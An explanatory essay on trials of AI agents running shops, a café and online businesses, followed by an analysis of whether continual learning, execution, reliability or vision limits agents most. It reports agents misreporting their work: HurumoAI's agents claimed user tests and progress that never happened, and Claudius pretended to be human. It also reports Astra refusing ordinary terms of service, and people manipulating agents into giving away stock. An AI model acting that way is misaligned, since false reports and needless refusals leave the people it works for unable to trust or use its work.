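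Claudius found suppliers for unusual requests but lost money. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a large loss. It also invented a conversation with a nonexistent person at Andon Labs, and later claimed to be a human who would deliver orders wearing a blue blazer.

For the second phase, later that year, Anthropic and Andon Labs used newer models and added customer records, inventory tools and payment links. The shop expanded to New York and London, its revenue improved and the loss-making weeks largely disappeared, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026). Anthropic credited much of this to a simple procedure that required Claudius to research the product and check the cost and delivery time before quoting a price. Customers got higher prices and longer waits, but the quotes were realistic.

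A second agent acted as chief executive to keep Claudius from being too generous. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Both agents were ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price until an employee pointed out that American law bans such contracts. A similar machine at the Wall Street Journal went bankrupt after reporters manipulated it into giving away all its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

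### Agents as one another's colleagues

The AI Village, which the nonprofit Sage started in April 2025, gives several agents their own computers and a shared group chat. They pursue an open-ended goal for days or weeks while the public watches online. The first goal was to choose a charity and raise as much money for it as possible. Four agents raised about $2,000 in a month, with some advice from viewers in the chat. When the goal was to perform acts of kindness, the agents sent unsolicited thank-you emails, including one that infuriated the programmer Rob Pike (Willison, 2026).

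In 2025 journalist Evan Ratliff founded HurumoAI, which was closer to an ordinary company and had five agents in jobs such as chief executive and head of technology. The agents could use email, Slack and the phone, and each had a document recording what it had done. Ratliff took part as a cofounder, and a computer science student helped him with the technical work. After about three months the company had a working prototype of a website that wastes time online on the user's behalf.

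Ratliff described the agents' failures in Wired and in his podcast, Shell Game. The agent acting as head of technology phoned him to report on user tests that had never happened. False claims like this went into the agents' memory documents, so the agents later treated them as facts. The agents also did nothing until something triggered them, and then didn't stop. When Ratliff joked that the company should hold an offsite, they exchanged more than 150 messages planning it and used up the prepaid credit they ran on. Limiting how many times each agent could speak made meetings more productive, but it couldn't stop agents from reporting progress they hadn't made.

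### A café in Stockholm

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm managed by Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini. According to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026), Mona was told to run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the details itself. It had a budget of about $21,000 and sent instructions to human baristas over Slack.

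Mona handled much of the setup well. It arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, opened accounts with wholesalers and got permits for outdoor seating, though the police returned one of its submissions for revision. It had more trouble with the daily routine. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used.

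Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspected that earlier orders had dropped out of Mona's context window, so it placed new ones without that information. That could explain the duplicate orders, and giving Mona a stock list in every session might prevent them. The missing information doesn't explain the tomatoes, because Mona could have checked those against the menu.

The café made more than $5,700 in sales in about its first four weeks, according to an Associated Press report in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). Less than $5,000 of the budget remained, but much of the money had been spent on one-time setup. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reported in November that customers made fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many of those days, Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café took in.

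Early sales averaged roughly $200 a day. Ten coffee drinkers would be unlikely to spend that much, so business seems to have declined once the novelty wore off. A human manager's wages would also exceed the revenue from ten purchases, so the café's main problem seems to be too few customers rather than the price of the agent. Nobody has run the same café with a human manager to see whether more customers would come.

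### A shop in San Francisco

An agent called Luna manages Andon Market, a shop that opened in San Francisco the same month. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and gave Luna $100,000, a company credit card and internet access, with instructions to open a shop and make a profit. Luna chose the name, stock, prices and opening hours, interviewed applicants by phone and selected the staff. It monitors the shop through security cameras and communicates with people by phone and email. Andon Labs formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay.

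The shop became widely known in August, when Luna decided to dismiss an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna's own handbook required a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days and allowed dismissal for repeated lateness. But the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory, according to an Andon Labs statement quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). Luna kept forgiving the employee until Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the rules and consider whether this person was right for the job. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out.

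Luna wrote a reasonable policy and made a defensible decision once it had the policy in front of it. But for weeks it did not remember the rule, notice that it applied or start a review on its own. The prompt from Andon Labs reminded Luna of the rule, indicated that it applied and started the review. The prompt also hinted at the answer, since few managers would take "think about whether this is really the right fit" as a neutral question.

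By September, $60,000 of the $100,000 was left, and revenue was far below the cost of Luna's tokens, according to an SFGate reporter's account on Slashdot. The reporter found the shop empty on a sunny weekday afternoon. Buying a can of Olipop soda meant picking up a telephone and asking Luna, which replied that the shop didn't sell lollipops. A human clerk stood at the counter but couldn't make the sale.

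### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

The newest trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, used the leading models of late 2026 and allowed no human help. Agents had to invent businesses and compete for the highest real profit. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the first results, from December 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. Every business had a bank account, a debit card, card payments, web hosting, a browser and email, and its agent could start other agents to help.

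The rules banned unsolicited messages to potential customers. The agents also had to offer easy refunds, deliver within 24 hours, and sell something customers couldn't get just by asking a chatbot. The businesses opened on 30 November and ran for 77 hours, and all 15 lost money. The table shows eight of them.

| Business | Sales | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Santa Picked Up | 4 | $177 |
| Rescheck Desk | 4 | $134 |
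| Same Day Funeral Programs | 2 | $503 |
| Translated by Tomorrow | 1 | $104 |
| Tacky & Bright | 0 | $95 |
| Jolly Take | 0 | $81 |
| Shack Atlas | 0 | $30 |
| Exhibit Volume | 0 | $18 |

The four businesses that sold something lost about $230 on average, while the four that sold nothing lost $56. Over such a short period, a ranking by profit therefore favors agents that spend little. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with no sales and an average loss of $89, but an agent that spent none of its $1,000 would have ranked higher.

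Astra spent only $65 per business on advertising, or $325 in total. Suppose each visitor cost $2 in advertising and one visitor in 100 bought something. Astra would have had about 162 visitors and a 20% chance of selling nothing, even with products that people wanted. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how little anyone can learn about a business from three days of sales. Few human founders would expect a profit by then either. CEO-Bench gives agents 500 days, though its customers are simulated.

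Faisal also reports that Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service. Accepting terms commits a company to a contract, so a cautious employee might ask a manager first. Under the rules, Astra had nobody to ask, so its refusals limited what its businesses could do.

Despite the losses, the trial is evidence of progress. Agents set up businesses that strangers could find and pay, without a person to restock shelves or remind them of their own rules. The businesses in the table made 11 sales. Only a year and a half earlier, Claudius had needed Andon Labs' staff to act as its suppliers. But online businesses are easier in one respect, because nobody has to unload deliveries.

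### Sorting the failures

Many failures in these trials involve more than one capability. The case of Luna's late employee involved both forgetting and failing to start necessary work. The table sorts further examples from Anthropic, The Next Web and Slashdot by the capability that seems to have been the main problem.

| Capability | Failure |
|---|---|
| Computer use | Luna chose a painter in Afghanistan for its San Francisco storefront, apparently after trouble with a website's location menu |
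| Onboarding | Claudius believed impostors about who they were and what authority they had |
| Persistent memory | Luna lost the staff schedule the day after opening and emailed every employee to ask someone to come in |
| Continual learning | Claudius dropped its employee discount after hearing that nearly all its customers were employees, then brought discounts back within days |
| Setting priorities | Claudius didn't take up an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online |
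| Coherence | The moon face in Luna's logo came out differently on the merchandise and the mural |
| Judging when to ask | Luna offered some applicants jobs after a single phone call of 5 to 15 minutes |
| Asynchronous communication | Two visitors spent about two weeks exchanging emails with Luna to buy two mugs |

Several small faults added up in the mug sale. Luna was offline when the visitors came, and nobody had authorized the clerk to take payment. Afterwards, payment links failed, Luna's instructions contradicted one another, some emails got no reply, and the mugs arrived broken. A shop assistant with permission to use the till would have avoided all of these problems except perhaps the breakage.

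Luna has also repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to remove it. The public accounts don't establish why. Luna may have poor vision, may have forgotten a correction, or may never have been corrected, and the employer would need a different remedy for each.

### Newer models and better procedures

Procedures and tools produced the clearest successes. Mandatory price checks made Claudius's quotes more realistic, and turn limits shortened the meetings at HurumoAI. In both cases the harness or the organizer enforced the rule, so the agent didn't have to remember it. The same approach could help Luna. If a weekly session had opened the handbook and the attendance record together, Luna would have caught the lateness after the third late shift, even with the same model.

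The effect of newer models is harder to isolate. Project Vend's second phase changed the model and the tools together, so it's unclear how much each contributed to its better finances. Andon Labs replayed the dismissal with several models. The Star reports that the most advanced reached the same decision as Luna, while weaker ones were more hesitant. This suggests that stronger models are more willing to act on a rule, but it doesn't show that they would remember the rule unprompted, which Luna had failed to do. The Star says Luna used Claude Opus 4.8, while The Next Web says it used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

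Other weaknesses have persisted despite upgrades. Claudius remained naive about contracts, security threats and impostors in the second phase. Memory problems recurred at the café and the shop in 2026, with models from two companies. None of Andon Labs' 2026 businesses has reported a profit, though poor locations, odd products and short trials could partly explain this.

### The people who keep a business running

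A business can look more autonomous than it is because people quietly correct the agent. A clerk at Andon Market told IEEE Spectrum, in an interview quoted by Slashdot, that he almost felt he was running the shop while Luna, the AI, kept a checklist. He sometimes ignores Luna's instructions to check something in the back because he would have to leave the shop floor unattended. Luna's records would show an instruction and no resulting problem. The clerk also called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off.

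Accounts differ widely on how much people intervene. *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's name, says that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and consults "the Board" when it lacks a tool or is unsure about strategy. The SFGate reporter wrote that people still have to approve every decision Luna makes. The answer may depend on what counts as a decision, since ordering greeting cards and dismissing an employee need different levels of approval. A complete log of human interventions would be better evidence than a post in the agent's name.

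The organizers also have an interest in the outcome. AI developers are the main customers for Andon Labs' evaluations, according to AI Engineer's *Andon Labs*. Since September the company has also offered outsiders a preview of Pion, the platform it uses to run its autonomous businesses. Success helps promote Pion, while amusing failures bring publicity and show why developers need evaluations. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, saw no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing. The reported failures may still be accurate, but organizers choose which of an agent's thousands of actions to describe.

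Publicity also affects who the customers are and how they behave. Some people visit the shop or the café because an AI runs it, and staff at Anthropic and the Wall Street Journal enjoyed trying to trick the agents. An ordinary shop gets fewer curious visitors and fewer odd requests, such as those for tungsten cubes.

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said that a human boss would have fired the tardy employee much sooner. That is plausible, but it is an opinion about one case. None of these trials gave a person the same budget, premises and instructions, and the café and shop trials were each run only once, so they don't show how much Luna differs from an inexperienced human shopkeeper.

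Shops also require physical work that a remote job doesn't. Platformer's *How much of my boss's job can AI do?* describes an earlier experiment that was closer to desk work. A reporter built an agent that took assignments from the editor and wrote the reporter's usual section of the newsletter. It went "pretty well," but the editor still decided what needed writing.

Profit figures also leave out the trouble a trial causes other people. When Mona makes a mistake, it often sends suppliers several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel an order. Willison considers it unethical to take up strangers' time like this, and argues that a person should approve any action that affects outsiders. That would protect the suppliers, but someone at Andon Labs would have to approve every supplier order before Mona sent it.

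## Which missing capability limits agents most

When an agent runs a shop badly, several weaknesses contribute, so people can blame different ones for the same failure. The best-known view is that agents can't yet do whole jobs because they lack continual learning, so they don't get better at a job as employees do.

### The case for continual learning

Dwarkesh Patel wrote in a 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, which he hosts, that he had spent probably more than a hundred hours building small language-model tools to tidy up transcripts, pick clips to post online and help write essays. He rated their work five out of ten, but it bothered him more that they didn't improve. A human editor who starts at five gets better, partly from Patel's comments and partly by noticing small things unprompted, while a model picks up some of his preferences during a session and loses them when it ends.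 Patel concluded that people are useful mainly because they build up context and learn from their failures. He thought that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared.

Patel doesn't think written notes can fix this. He imagines teaching the saxophone by letting a student make one attempt, writing down what went wrong, and handing the notes to a new student who has never played. However good the notes become, no student will play well on the first try. He had also seen Claude Code undo an improvement they had made together, because its summary of the session left out the reason for the improvement.

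*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* points out that AI developers pay to train models in specific skills, such as using a browser or building a financial model in Excel. Patel reasons that this would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job. He accepts that it's cheaper to teach a common skill like using a browser once than to have every copy of a model learn it separately, but he thinks most jobs also depend on skills that only one company needs. For example, a biologist he met spends time deciding whether dots on slides are macrophages (a type of immune cell) or just look like them. A developer could train a model to do this, but it wouldn't pay to build a separate training program for each small task in each laboratory.

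Patel held the same view in August 2026, arguing in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that AI can't do whole jobs as well as people if it can carry only text files between sessions.

In an October 2025 paper, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues found something similar. They scored models on ten broad human abilities, and the models scored lowest on long-term memory storage. This shows where models differ most from people, but not how much improving an agent's memory would help it do a job. That depends on how much the job relies on memory and how well notes and search can substitute for it.

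### The case that agents fail for other reasons

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied under Patel's June essay that something other than an inability to learn on the job limits agents on most useful tasks. At the time, agents did worse than people on software work that took a person three hours. Greenblatt attributed this to agents being bad at pursuing tasks, or generally confused. A person who spends three hours on an unfamiliar problem hasn't had months to learn the job either, so a lack of learning on the job can't explain why the agent does worse.

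His example is out of date, since METR's November results suggest that recent models can finish software tasks that take a person about a week. But his reasoning still applies to other work. On the Remote Labor Index, the agent gets a complete brief and all the files, and has no earlier sessions to remember. The best agent still falls short of the professional on nearly six in ten projects. The professionals had years of practice in their trade, but neither they nor the agent needed months of experience at the client's company.

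Greenblatt also considers the learning problem a matter of degree. Agents need more examples than people do and are worse at judging whether their own work went well, but both weaknesses are shrinking. He thought ordinary fine-tuning (further training on examples) with a little reinforcement learning would probably fix Patel's podcast tools, but developers hadn't turned it into an easy-to-use product.

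Two people at Anthropic were more optimistic about continual learning. According to Transformer, chief executive Dario Amodei said in August 2025 that it might be easier than it seemed, and researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. A year after Amodei's remark, Patel was still writing about it as something that didn't work yet.

In February 2026 Amodei told Patel that there was a good chance of solving learning on the job within a year or two, but that agents might not need it. Training already gives models very broad knowledge. They also learn from what they read within a session, which Amodei called a somewhat weaker and shorter-lived version of learning on the job. A person would need days or weeks to read a million tokens. Amodei's hunch was that in one to three years an AI video editor would match a human with six months' experience. Patel gave even odds that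 by 2032 AI would be able to learn any white-collar job as well as a person does.

Their main disagreement emerged over programming. Amodei said that customers seldom complain that Claude Code lacks a year's experience at their company. Patel answered that programming is unusual because the code itself serves as an external memory. Amodei thought this supported his point, since the model had read in one session what a new programmer might need six months to learn. The question for other jobs is therefore how much of an experienced employee's knowledge is in a form an agent can read, and how much of that the agent can use.

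Some of the other replies concern a different question. Transformer quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who argued that models could transform the world without continual learning. That could be true even if no agent ever filled an operations analyst's job, because companies can get a lot of value from agents that do single tasks.

Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes about AI, thinks agents lack something that is hard to name. This is difficult to test because nobody can improve an unnamed capability and measure the effect. His view would gain support if agents kept failing even after they had every capability on the usual list.

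### Finding a bottleneck by improving one part

To find which capability limits an agent most, a researcher can improve one capability at a time, leave the rest unchanged, and measure how much the overall result improves. The capability whose improvement brings the largest gain is the bottleneck. Counting the failures caused by each missing capability is easier but can give a different answer.

AutoBuddy-Bench, in which agents find work in an employee's messages and then do it, makes the method easy to apply. Chen and colleagues report recall, the share of tasks an agent finds, and execution, its average score on the tasks it finds. The overall score is roughly:

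score = recall × execution

The gains from perfecting each part are then:

gain from perfect discovery = (1 − recall) × execution

gain from perfect execution = recall × (1 − execution)

Claude Opus 5.5 has a recall of 0.947 and an execution score of 0.739. Perfect discovery would add about 0.04 (0.053 × 0.739), while perfect execution would add about 0.25 (0.947 × 0.261). The table gives the same calculation for five models.

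| Model | Recall | Execution | Gain from perfect discovery | Gain from perfect execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.947 | 0.739 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.853 | 0.697 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.989 | 0.548 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.697 | 0.430 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.503 | 0.471 | 0.23 | 0.27 |

Haiku 4.5 would gain slightly more from perfecting the tasks it already finds than from finding the ones it misses. It misses about 60 of the 120 tasks. If it found those and did them at its usual standard, it would earn only about 28 of the 60 points, while doing its other 60 tasks perfectly would earn about 32 more points. Recovering the last 32 points of lost credit requires both improvements. Counting failures can therefore make discovery look more limiting than it is, because the missed tasks make up 65% of the credit Haiku loses.

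In general, perfect execution brings the larger gain whenever recall is higher than execution, as it is for all 17 models. Weak models do lose most of their credit at discovery, as Chen and colleagues conclude, but better execution would still help them more than better discovery would.

The calculation assumes that missed tasks are no harder than found ones. If Haiku overlooks requests because they are complicated, it would probably do them badly too, so finding them would help less. If the missed tasks were easy enough for Haiku to score above about 0.54 on them, discovery would become its bottleneck. The conclusion is safe for Opus 5.5 because it misses so few tasks that doing all of them perfectly would add only 0.05.

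The result also depends on how finely someone divides the work. "Execution" covers knowing the company's rules, deciding when to ask, choosing the right recipients and getting the content right. For the five strongest models, wrong or incomplete content accounts for 22–44% of lost credit, stopping to ask for 19–44%, and acting on the wrong target for 7–25%. Execution is no longer one dominant problem when it is split this way. The method also doesn't account for how hard each improvement would be. A company may prefer a small gain that needs only a better prompt to a large one that needs a new model.

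### Testing learning and memory

AutoBuddy-Bench can't test Patel's answer, because its agents start each day with no earlier experience. Other tests can, by comparing the same agent with and without the missing capability.

An agent in EdgeBench scored 6.9 points higher out of 100 when it kept its work and feedback for 12 hours than when it started again every two. In Continual Learning Bench, the best agent gained about a quarter of its missing points through experience. Both gains leave most of the shortfall, but this is weak evidence against Patel because he is comparing agents with people who have been in a job for six months. These tests don't run for months, and they measure how much today's agents gain from experience, which he considers inadequate. Testing his claim would require knowing how much an agent would gain if it learned as well as a person.

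In *The Agent's First Day*, hints from people more than tripled GPT-4o's score on some hard tasks, while the lessons it drew itself hardly helped. An agent that could work out such hints for itself would have done far better, though the hints probably contained more than an employee would have learned the day before.

Finding information can also be the bottleneck. In WorkWorlds, agents met 68% of criteria. By the method's estimate, they would meet about 84% if they read all the needed evidence, and about 79% if they instead made perfect use of the evidence they already found. The 84% estimate assumes, as before, that the unread evidence is no harder to use. A company could fix part of the problem by organizing its drive, since files are easier to supply than experience.

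Some memory tests can't show which missing capability limits an agent most. DolphinBench leaves out the tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna would have failed for reasons other than memory, so memory was bound to look like that model's main problem. A benchmark made up of visual puzzles would make vision look like the main problem in the same way.

Tests of how agents store experience partly support both Patel and Amodei. In Continual Learning Bench, GPT-5.4 improved much less when it kept its own notes than when it had its whole history in the context window, which seems to justify Patel's distrust of notes. The result also supports Amodei, because keeping the history in context didn't change the model's weights.

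Six months of work would not fit in a million-token context window. At Aschenbrenner's rate of 100 tokens a minute, a person gets through about 48,000 tokens in an eight-hour day and 6 million in six working months, not counting everything they saw or heard but never put into words. Amodei says that longer windows are an engineering problem. Patel replied that window sizes had barely grown for about two years and that people find models get worse at using very long contexts. Amodei said performance can decline when developers train a model on shorter contexts than it later has to handle.

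Agents may still get better at using notes. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that newer models use their memories more successfully, and that this will make memories quite useful as a form of continual learning during 2026 and 2027. In its example, Claude ignored an irrelevant note about an apple at the start of its context, while Kimi K2.5 always brought it up.

### Plain reliability

Perhaps agents have the abilities a job needs but don't use them consistently. Amodei made a similar point in February, when he said that computer use had to become more reliable and that this was one of the things holding back deployment. By his recollection, models had gone from about 15% to between 65% and 70% on OSWorld. They have since passed 80% on a corrected version, and the leading models complete most of the steps in much longer tasks. Agents still can't hold most jobs, so either computer use must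 become even more reliable or something else is also limiting them.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency directly, using 544 questions that most people find easy, in groups of four close variants. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 85.8%.

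Researchers can apply the same method for finding bottlenecks to inconsistency by scoring an agent on the best of its several attempts at each task. By that measure the five best models scored 100% on *Humanity's First Exam*, so inconsistency explains their whole shortfall. It explains less on harder work, such as making useful suggestions to a simulated phone user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 42% of attempts at this and completed 61% of the tasks at least once in four tries, so perfect consistency would have added 19 points and left 39% of the tasks unsolved.

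A company can get some of this consistency by running an agent several times and keeping the best result, if someone can tell which result is best. Picking the best result is easier for a program that has to pass a set of tests than for the report on late deliveries.

Reliability also differs from memory and learning because it describes how often an agent fails without identifying the cause. An agent that sometimes counts lateness from the wrong date may have forgotten the rule, failed to search for it, or misread a column. A developer told only to make the agent more reliable therefore wouldn't know what to change.

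### Visual perception

Vision is the bottleneck on *Humanity's First Exam*, where errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. However, the best models have little left to gain on this test. If the same share holds for them, perfect vision would raise a single-try score of 97% to about 99%, and fixing every other error would add less than one point.

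The questions may also exaggerate how much vision matters. Kelly and colleagues started from failures people had shared on social media, and kept a new question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once. Errors on questions chosen this way may not resemble the errors agents make in office work.

Models do far worse on harder visual tests. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) set 85 puzzles, some of which involve counting faces or separate regions in a picture. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best of the July models, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. On *HumanSightBench* (2026), from November, none of the first eight models solved 16% of the 2,876 items in any of three runs, and counting was the worst area. GPT-6 Astra, added later, took sole first place in 11 of the 21 abilities, so the weakness varies a good deal by visual skill.

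Yet Fable 5 was the best model on HANDBOOK.md in July and made the most money in CEO-Bench. Agents can avoid much of the visual work in an office job by reading files and running code. An agent doing an operations analyst's job can count late deliveries in a table without looking at a chart. Poor vision would matter more if the agent were doing the job of a video editor or an architect.

It can't explain Patel's disappointment, because his tools read and wrote text. In June 2025 he rated such tools five out of ten, and in February 2026 he gave them perhaps seven for picking clips from a transcript. The ratings are casual and cover slightly different tasks, but they suggest that newer models got better at his work without learning anything from him.

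Visual errors can also make an agent's work harder to check. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failed attempts by 24 models on visual tasks. It attributed 53% to misreading what was visible, 41% to wrong inferences about things that weren't visible, such as a person's intention, and 5% to abstract reasoning. When at least five models failed the same task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason. A second model reviewing a design may therefore miss the same fault as the first, even if the two come from different companies.

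### When the answer changes

Which gap matters most depends partly on how long the worker stays in the job. As a hypothetical example, suppose a new employee starts at 40% of an experienced colleague's output and improves steadily to 100% after six months, while an agent produces 70% from the first day and never improves.

| Length of the job | Employee's average output | Agent's average output |
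|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 60% | 70% |
| 1 year | 85% | 70% |
| 2 years | 92.5% | 70% |

On a four-month contract, the agent does more than the employee even though it learns nothing. Over a year it falls behind, but a better model could catch up without learning if it started at 85%, or at 92.5% over two years. Patel and Greenblatt could therefore both be right, Patel about long employment and Greenblatt about shorter work. A real agent's output wouldn't stay flat, because agents get some benefit from notes and a company may replace the model several times in two years.

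The parts can sometimes substitute for one another. A weekly session in which the agent opens the handbook alongside the attendance record can replace the memory that Luna lacked. Many copies of an agent could also make up for slow learning. In a reply to Patel's December essay, a writer of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, argued that a model might need a thousand times more data than a person and still learn a new job faster, if tens of thousands of copies collected the data together. This could work for bookkeeping rules that many companies share, but not for learning that one carrier sends its file twice after public holidays, because only the agent at that company would see it happen.

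In other cases the parts multiply, as recall (finding tasks) and execution (doing them) do in AutoBuddy-Bench. Finding every task would add 0.23 to Haiku 4.5's score at its current level of execution, but would add 0.50 if it already did every task perfectly. Memory and judgment may be linked in the same way, since a better memory helps little if an agent ignores its own notes, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in YC-Bench.

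Even within one benchmark, the main problem depends on the type of work. Across all the models Chen and colleagues tested, agents stopped to ask in 29% of attempts at tasks in business systems, often because two requests on the same day concerned the same account and the agent mistook two separate tasks for conflicting rules. In work with documents and messages, the most distinctive fault was choosing the wrong recipients, channel or document, which happened in 21% of attempts. In research tasks, 28% of attempts had wrong or incomplete content.

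GPT-6.1 Sol often stops to ask questions, so an employer could get much more out of it by having someone available to answer them. Opus 5.5 seldom stops, so the same person would probably be more useful checking its finished work.
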